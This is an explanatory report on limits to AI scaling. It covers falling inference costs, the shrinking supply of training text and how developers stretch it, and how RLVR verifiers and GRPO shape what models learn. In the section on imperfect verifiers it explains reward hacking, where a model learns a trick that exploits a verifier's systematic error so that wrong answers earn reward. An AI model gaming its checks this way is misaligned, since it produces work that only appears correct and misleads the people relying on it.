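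At the fastest rate in the range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slowest, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the fall may slow, since models below some size probably can't be capable agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the measured fall in cost may overstate how much customers gain.

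### What the price studies found

Earlier estimates of falling prices are of limited use here because they are based on the price per token, not on how many tokens a model uses. On that basis, Epoch AI found that the price of a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. A reasoning model with cheap tokens can still cost a lot to run if it uses many of them.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it used. The paper covers April 2024 to November 2025 and concentrates on models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on a practice version of the AIME. These rates support Epoch AI's range.

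The same study also supports Ord, finding that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The 3- to 18-fold range rests on only five to seven models per benchmark, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its speed.

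Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running each benchmark had stayed constant. Progress would have been about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, about 15 percent slower on the AIME, and about 20 percent slower on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with mathematics and programming without directly making inference more expensive, which would support Epoch AI's side of the argument.

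A later Epoch AI study, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of accuracy had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the study used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens models actually consumed. In its most striking example, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from 30 cents with o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in under 18 months.

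Prices fell fastest for new capabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell by an average of 66 percent a quarter when that level was new and 32 percent a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. A possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. In that case, part of a new model's price is profit, and the cost of computation falls more slowly than the price. The figures also assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model, which few do.

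*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much smaller fall using a different measure, the change in posted token prices across the whole market for models of equal capability. Zhu estimated that these prices fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. Even among the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, token prices fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The levels chosen probably explain part of the gap, since Gundlach and colleagues also found a fall of only 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31-fold for the strongest.

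The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also reported a trend in cost per completed task, which the November revision withdraws. Three ways of calculating the trend gave rises of 36 and 120 percent a year and a fall of 38 percent, and none was distinguishable from zero. The data contained only one count of each model's tokens per task, from July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. The withdrawn result is therefore not evidence for or against the 13-fold fall.

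| Study | What the price buys | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier series | a token from a model with a fixed score | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | a benchmark question at a fixed score | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run at the record score | 3 to 18 times dearer |
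| Zhu | a token at constant capability, whole market | 1.7 times cheaper |
| Zhu | a completed task at constant capability | unknown |

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, while Ord's worry about hourly costs concerns agents that work for hours. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' study that most resembles such work. The central estimate for that benchmark was a 4.7-fold annual fall in price, but the 90 percent interval ran from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall.

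### When a delay becomes a limit

Suppose a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it and is worth $500 to a typical customer. The price has to fall 100-fold before that customer would pay it, which takes two years if it falls tenfold a year and almost three if it falls fivefold. If every new capability starts out 100 times too expensive, ordinary customers stay two or three years behind the frontier, but what they can afford improves as fast as the frontier does.

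The wait for a new capability to become affordable grows if launch prices rise faster than the value of the work. With launch prices tripling each year and the price of each existing capability falling tenfold, the wait grows by almost six months every year, and affordable AI improves at about two thirds of the frontier's pace. With the least favourable of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, where launch prices rise 18-fold a year and existing capabilities get only five times cheaper, it improves at little more than a third of the frontier's pace. Ord predicted this gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying for. It would slow AI's spread through the economy even if frontier progress did not slow.

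Whether longer reasoning costs too much at the frontier depends on whether anyone will pay the launch price. A drug company with a valuable problem might, and long tasks may be worth disproportionately more than short ones. But Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that falling prices give everyone else a reason to wait. A developer whose lead lasts only a few months then has little time to recover its costs.

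Developers also pay for inference when they train and test models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt each task many times, so if attempts become ten times as long, the same number of them costs ten times as much. Testing new models becomes more expensive for the same reason. These costs could directly slow progress at the frontier, and distillation would not help much, because it requires a stronger model to imitate.

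Better hardware would help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Developers' costs may still rise if they use the extra capacity for longer attempts at the same tasks. But if it lets them run more attempts for the same money, reinforcement learning can keep growing for longer than Ord expected.

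## How much training data is left

Developers can buy more chips, but spending more does little to increase the amount of human writing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both trends continue, developers will eventually have used all the text worth using.

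### Counting the public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made the best-known attempt to estimate when training data will run out. They combined five estimates of the amount of ordinary web text, based on the number of internet users, the largest social platforms, the number of indexed websites, Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages) and all human speech. The combined range was 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, and they were least confident in the top of it.

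High-quality text was much scarcer. Developers' training datasets were roughly half filtered web pages and half books, scientific papers, code and news. The researchers counted the available books, papers and public code, assumed these would make up 30 to 50 percent of an ideal dataset, and estimated the total stock at about 9 trillion words. That stock grew 4 to 5 percent a year, while training datasets grew by more than 50 percent. The central estimate was that developers would run out of high-quality text in mid-2024.

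The 2024 revision moved the date to 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which made the high-quality stock about five times larger. They had also found that a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. These corrections raise the original 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The revision's own estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

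To project how much text developers would want, the researchers averaged two forecasts, one that extended the past growth of datasets and one that started from projected compute. With 20 tokens per parameter and C = 6ND, the best number of training tokens is D = √(20C/6), so a run of 5 × 10^28 operations calls for about 400 trillion tokens. Projected demand reached the projected supply in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who overtrain, using a smaller model and more text than the formula recommends, would reach that limit sooner. Overtraining by a factor of five moved the date to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

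The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand for training data but underestimated the supply. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, in April 2024. That was more than the forecast's estimate of all the good text available, yet the supply did not run out. The 2024 forecast could fail in the same way, because it also depends on which text counts as usable.

Training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year, from 370 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, according to a table by Epoch AI. Another year at that pace would have brought them to about 90 trillion, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion. Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because the table lists only 23 trillion for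 a smaller model released the same day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their datasets, which may be larger than the known ones. The formula puts the best amount of text for training Grok 4 at roughly 41 trillion tokens if all 5 × 10^26 operations went into pretraining, or 29 trillion if half went into reinforcement learning. Known datasets are about a tenth of the estimated stock, and about as large as compute-optimal training requires.

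### When data stops growing

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. The re-estimated Chinchilla formula puts its loss at 0.0232 nats above the floor. The limited number of parameters accounts for 0.0126 of that and the limited text for 0.0106. If the amount of text stops growing, more compute can reduce only the part due to limited parameters.

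| Compute | Loss above the floor, text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Loss above the floor, unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^28 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 10 times as much | 0.0162 | 0.0154 |
| 100 times as much | 0.0131 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.0117 | 0.0068 |
| no limit | 0.0106 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute is almost as useful as it would have been with unlimited text. After that the returns shrink, and even an infinitely large model would only match what 80 times the compute would achieve with enough text. Epoch AI's version, which uses the original 2022 constants, gives about 100 times.

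The formula probably understates the problem. It adds the two parts separately, so it predicts that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes and four amounts of text, and found that the shortage hurt larger models more.

Since text should grow with the square root of compute, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. A remedy that doubles the useful text would therefore delay the shortage by about ten months, and one that multiplies it by five would delay it by two years.

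### Repeating the same text

The easiest remedy is to train on the same text again. One pass through a dataset is an epoch, and most early language models were trained for only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much further epochs help. In one set of experiments, they kept compute constant and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

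They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D' is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15. For a developer with 30 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

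| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 60 trillion | 59 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 120 trillion | 112 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 480 trillion | 314 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 1,200 trillion | 447 trillion | 8% |
| no limit | no limit | 480 trillion | 0% |

Repetition can make the text worth at most 16 times its size in new text. Long before that limit, each further pass takes as much compute as the first but improves the model very little. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so this gain does not add to it.

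Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repetition loses its value sooner than the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicts. To measure the value of repeated tokens directly, they trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text, which agrees with the older result. But at up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens had lost half their value on average after four or five passes, while the formula predicts about 25.

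Repeating text can also increase a model's loss. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The older formula cannot represent this because it never gives a repeated token a value below zero. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this harm in models trained on the same text 44 times, and noted that their formula underestimated the loss of such models.

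Too many passes over the same text cause overfitting, in which a model memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Larger models can memorise more. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. A developer who has used up the web has a fixed body of text, so the best number of passes may be lower for the largest models than for the small ones in these studies.

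Chai and Xiong predicted that a model trained on 500 million unique tokens would reach its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Any further compute made the model worse, however they divided it between parameters and passes. Training at that optimum takes about 40 times the compute of the best single pass over the same text. If that ratio held for frontier models, repeating data would allow a little over two years of compute growth at fivefold per year.

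### Getting more from each token

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, but a different recipe can prevent much of the overfitting. Developers usually use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. They typically set weight decay to 0.1.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become when trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for both was about 30 times higher than usual, and once it was tuned, larger models always did better. Extrapolating the curve to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43.

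They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random numbers and reads the text in a different order, so each learns somewhat different patterns. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The predicted loss for an unlimited number of these models, with settings tuned for ensembling, was 3.27.

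Kim and colleagues estimated that combining larger models with larger ensembles could match the standard recipe's best result with 5.17 times less text, which would delay a data shortage by two years. However, the estimate compares the limits of fitted curves, and reaching the ensemble's limit would require infinitely many infinitely large models. Running an ensemble also takes more compute, because every model in it has to process every request. Distillation mostly solves that problem. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 percent of the benefit.

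A test on mathematical text was closer to what developers do. Kim and colleagues took an existing model and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, using repetition and ensembling. The result outperformed a model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens.

Other methods add less. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with randomly hidden words, which makes memorising harder. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text, or four months. It required two passes through the model for each batch. They did not combine it with ensembling, so multiplying 1.3 by 5.17 to estimate their combined effect would be a guess.

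*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) presents diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of predicting from left to right, as a better way to reuse scarce text. Experiments by Xu and colleagues weaken that claim. With ordinary weight decay, their diffusion model did reach a lower loss than the conventional one, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the conventional one 3.42. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from training the conventional model with too little weight decay.

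### Text written by models

Language models can produce text far faster than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Such text adds to the supply of useful training data only if a model can learn something from it.

The best-known warning, from Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, is that if each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the models drift away from real data and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this to the loss of information about the real data at each generation.

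To see how errors build up, suppose a "model" is just an estimate of people's average height, based on measurements of 100 people. If heights vary by about 10 centimetres, the estimate is typically off by 1 centimetre. The next model is based only on 100 imaginary people generated from that estimate, so it carries over the first error and adds a new one. After 100 generations, the typical error is 10 centimetres, as large as the variation in height between people.

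If each model keeps all the earlier data, including the 100 real measurements, the second generation's new error affects only half the data, the third's only a third, and so on. The total error stays below about 1.3 centimetres, however many generations follow.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models and other generative models collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data, but not when synthetic data was added to the real data. The second case is closer to what happens in practice, because older web text remains available as synthetic text accumulates.

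Avoiding collapse does not by itself improve a model, however. In the second version of the example, the errors stay small, but adding imaginary people never makes the estimate more accurate than the real measurements alone did. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to results in which models trained on accumulated data with too much synthetic material performed worse than models trained on real data alone. To improve a model, synthetic text has to contain something the model would not have learned from the original text. It might come from a stronger model, present known facts more clearly, or have passed a check that removed wrong answers.

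Developers consider synthetic text useful. The South Korean model Solar Open trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, 4.5 trillion of them written by other models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) puts the synthetic share at up to 64 percent in the later phases of training. Solar Open's developers turned to synthetic text because good Korean text was scarce, and English-language developers may later face the same shortage.

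*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a family of open models whose datasets total about 21.6 terabytes. Only a quarter of that is web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is reasoning in mathematics and code, worked solutions, planning, games and rewritten text. Neither report compares its model with one trained on the same amount of new human text, so the reports are better evidence of what data developers use than of how much that data helps.

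### Private, visual and paid-for data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, roughly as much as their upper estimate for the whole indexed web. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But several competing companies hold this text, much of it is poor quality, and people didn't expect anyone to train AI on their private messages when they wrote them.

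Images and video add less training data than their file sizes suggest, because an image counts for only about 30 tokens. The 2022 study estimated that 8 to 23 trillion images were online, equivalent to 240 to 690 trillion tokens. Even if a language model learned as much from those tokens as from text, they would extend the supply of training data by only nine months to a year and a half. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that a fixed budget of text and image tokens worked best when the images were introduced early and made up a small share, which suggests that images work better as a supplement to text than as a replacement for it.

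Code has helped more. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python programs into English text, the effect was like having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests without code. Developers now routinely include code, so today's models already have most of that gain.

Companies can also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is far too expensive for general pretraining, but a developer can afford small amounts of expert work in fields where the web has little material.

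### The case for a wall

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still said that pretraining would run out of data, and he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research.

The disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support him. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. That is evidence that a larger pretraining run was a poor investment at the time, but it doesn't show that a lack of text was the reason.

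A stronger argument is that developers now build models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, the parameters form many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token. The trend is towards even smaller fractions. Kimi (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that activates 16 of its 896 experts.

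Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model can be very large for the compute it uses. But each expert learns from only some of the tokens. Suppose that a model needs 20 tokens for every parameter, active or not. A model with 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need √33, or about 5.7, times as much text as an ordinary model with the same training compute. The 300 trillion tokens would then run out at about 8 × 10^26 operations instead of 2.7 × 10^28. The largest training runs may already have passed the lower figure.

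DeepSeek-V4-Pro did have about 21 tokens per parameter, but this is probably a coincidence, because the smaller V4 model, with 284 billion parameters, trained on almost the same amount of text and had 113. DeepSeek apparently gave both models most of the text it had. Lower running costs are another reason for developers to use a lot of text. Sparse models could exhaust the stock early if they need 20 tokens per parameter, but that remains an assumption.

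### The case for a rising cost

Villalobos and colleagues, who did most to publicise the shortage, expect developers to overcome it. Epoch AI says the leading companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and will shift money towards data as it becomes scarce. Developers also have several remedies available, so they don't depend on a single breakthrough. Better regularisation and ensembling might delay the shortage by two years, images by around one, and synthetic text by an unknown amount.

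Most of these methods make up for missing text with compute, which is still growing quickly, but they need a lot of it. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by using larger models and more passes over the data, but the best results took about 7,000 times the compute of an ordinary run. A data shortage would therefore raise spending on chips and electricity even if it never stopped progress.

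A shortage of training data seems more likely to make scaling increasingly expensive than to stop it, because known datasets are still far smaller than the estimated stock of text and several remedies have worked in controlled tests. But those tests were small. The largest runs by Muennighoff and colleagues processed 900 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of what DeepSeek used, and the 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency comes from experiments with 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain will persist with more text. If it shrank to twofold at 30 trillion tokens, it would delay a shortage by ten months instead of two years.

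## How far progress depends on checking answers

Reinforcement learning needs no new human text, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. But it does need a way to check which attempts succeeded, and experts may disagree about whether a legal opinion or a business plan is good. If reinforcement learning improves only what developers can check, progress could stall outside a few fields even with plenty of compute and text.

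### One training step

In each RLVR training step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares the answers to the same problem and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer like this:

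A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that problem. If two of eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +2.6, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get all eight wrong 92 percent of the time. It therefore rarely learns from problems at the edge of its ability, which are the ones it could learn the most from.

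Different tasks need different verifiers. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 tasks:

| Task | Number | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | compares the final answer with a known one |
| Programming | 24,000 | runs the code and counts the test cases it passes |
| Science | 25,000 | compares the answer with a known solution |
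| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | runs a program that checks the solution |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | checks rules such as "three paragraphs" |

The last row shows that a verifier may check very little. A program can count the paragraphs in an essay about machine learning but cannot assess its quality.

Even where answers exist, making a usable answer key takes work. NVIDIA started with a collection of 274,000 science problems and removed those without a known solution. It then had GPT-4o compare the remaining solutions with answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept only the problems where they matched. This filter removes faulty solutions, but it also removes problems that were too hard for DeepSeek-R1.

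The speed of checking matters as much as its accuracy. NVIDIA trained on batches of 256 problems with 16 answers each, or 4,096 answers per step. If an expert spent an hour checking each answer, a single step would take about two working years.

### The verifier's law

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this dependence into a general claim. The verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

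| Property | Meaning | Work that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | everyone agrees what a good answer is | writing a novel |
| Fast to verify | a check takes seconds | testing whether a diet improves health |
| Scalable to verify | many checks can run at once | experiments that share one telescope |
| Low noise | the check closely tracks quality | code with few test cases |
| Continuous reward | it is easy to rank many answers | a puzzle with one right answer |

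A task can be much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking every claim in an essay, however, can take longer than writing it. Wei stresses that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. Once somebody has written the answer key or the test cases, a computer can check any number of answers.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, proposed a similar rule in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. He called verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn, because it determines how much a model can practise. To practise, the model has to be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward for good ones.

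Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of them have the first four properties. But he notes that benchmarks without those properties tend not to become popular, so the evidence shows that models do well on checkable tasks without comparing them with uncheckable ones. "Proportional" is also too precise, because nobody has a scale for verifiability. The law is best read as a plausible account of how reinforcement learning works. It leaves open how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else.

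Some problems have answers valuable enough that it doesn't matter if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions to a single problem, scores them, and keeps improving the best ones. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

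p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model is right 1 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in six is right. With 100,000 answers, the verifier accepts about 1,000 right ones and 5,000 wrong ones, so the proportion stays the same.

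| Share of answers that are right | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, has to be below about 1.2 percent for 90 percent of accepted answers to be right. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, f has to be below about 0.11 percent, roughly an eleventh of the earlier limit.

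Accepted answers become less reliable if the verifier also rejects right answers. If the verifier with f = 5 percent rejects half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69 to 53 percent at p = 10 percent. A second check can help a lot, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and it adds nothing if it misses the same errors. Two independent checks that each pass 5 percent of wrong answers together pass 0.25 percent, which raises the 17 percent in the table to 80 percent.

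In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on simple programming tasks. They had models write many solutions and used the unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They ran the accepted solutions through much larger test suites to see which were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

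Solutions that passed the tests were more likely to be faulty if they came from weaker models. The formula predicts this even when the tests catch the same proportion of every model's errors. For many of the weaker models, a solution that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked solution from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy, no matter how many samples it draws.

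Extra attempts could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues added 1 point for each correct solution and subtracted points for each faulty one. When a faulty solution lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. Models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be faulty.

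The models and tasks were simple by current standards, and most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Better tests would therefore raise the limit. But the formula applies wherever a verifier accepts some wrong answers, not only in programming.

In training, a model can also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The average reward is p + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of answers that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, so it rises if either does. Scattered errors do limited damage, because right answers still earn rewards more often than wrong ones. A systematic error is much more harmful. If every answer that contains a certain trick passes, the model can earn full reward by using the trick every time, and f climbs towards 100 percent during training.

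### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Even a perfect verifier can select only from answers the model has written. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

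Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers concluded that RLVR brings out abilities the base model already has and removes some of its rarer solutions, while distillation from a stronger model could add new abilities.

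One objection is that the base models may have been guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set that the models could still solve. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addressed the same objection with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It concluded that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning.

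Others replied that the training had been too short. NVIDIA trained its small model for about 16,000 GPU-hours and repeatedly had to restart after progress stalled. Success on the first attempt rose by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't show new abilities, since a model can improve its first attempt by becoming more reliable. A related project, ProRL, tested for new abilities more directly. Its long training extended the range of solvable problems on some difficult tasks and reached a plateau on others, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *BroRL* (2025) proposed also scaling the number of answers drawn per problem, which makes it less likely that all of them are wrong.

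Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, then checked whether the base models' lead at large k was real. Yang counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead with few attempts and significantly behind with more, on the same problems. Only one of the nine public models tested at the usual length limits met this standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of models tested. The length limits also distorted the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31 percent of its answers and the trained version in 12 percent, so some of the apparent benefit of training came from shorter answers.

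On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem, but two with 7 billion parameters did not. In a controlled experiment with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four versions that Yang trained with GRPO fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

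Yang also found that the losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model had solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On about 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve, training had made the model repeat the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier, so RLVR doesn't uniformly narrow what a model can do.

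Overtraining is a cause that developers could fix. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, its success rate on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent on the first attempt but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent within 256 attempts. Most of the training had gone into problems the model could already solve. The model did learn to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

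When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than the base model did. GRPO as described above learns nothing from problems where every attempt fails. Learning from them requires a method that makes failed attempts less likely even when there is no success to compare them with.

Cai and colleagues instead found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher, and then continued with ordinary RLVR. Over three rounds, success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' point about distillation, since the new ideas came from the teacher and reinforcement learning made them reliable.

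Two smaller experiments suggest why short training adds little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or both ways. With reinforcement learning, the model trained on both methods learned to choose the right one. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent on harder problems and never developed the other.

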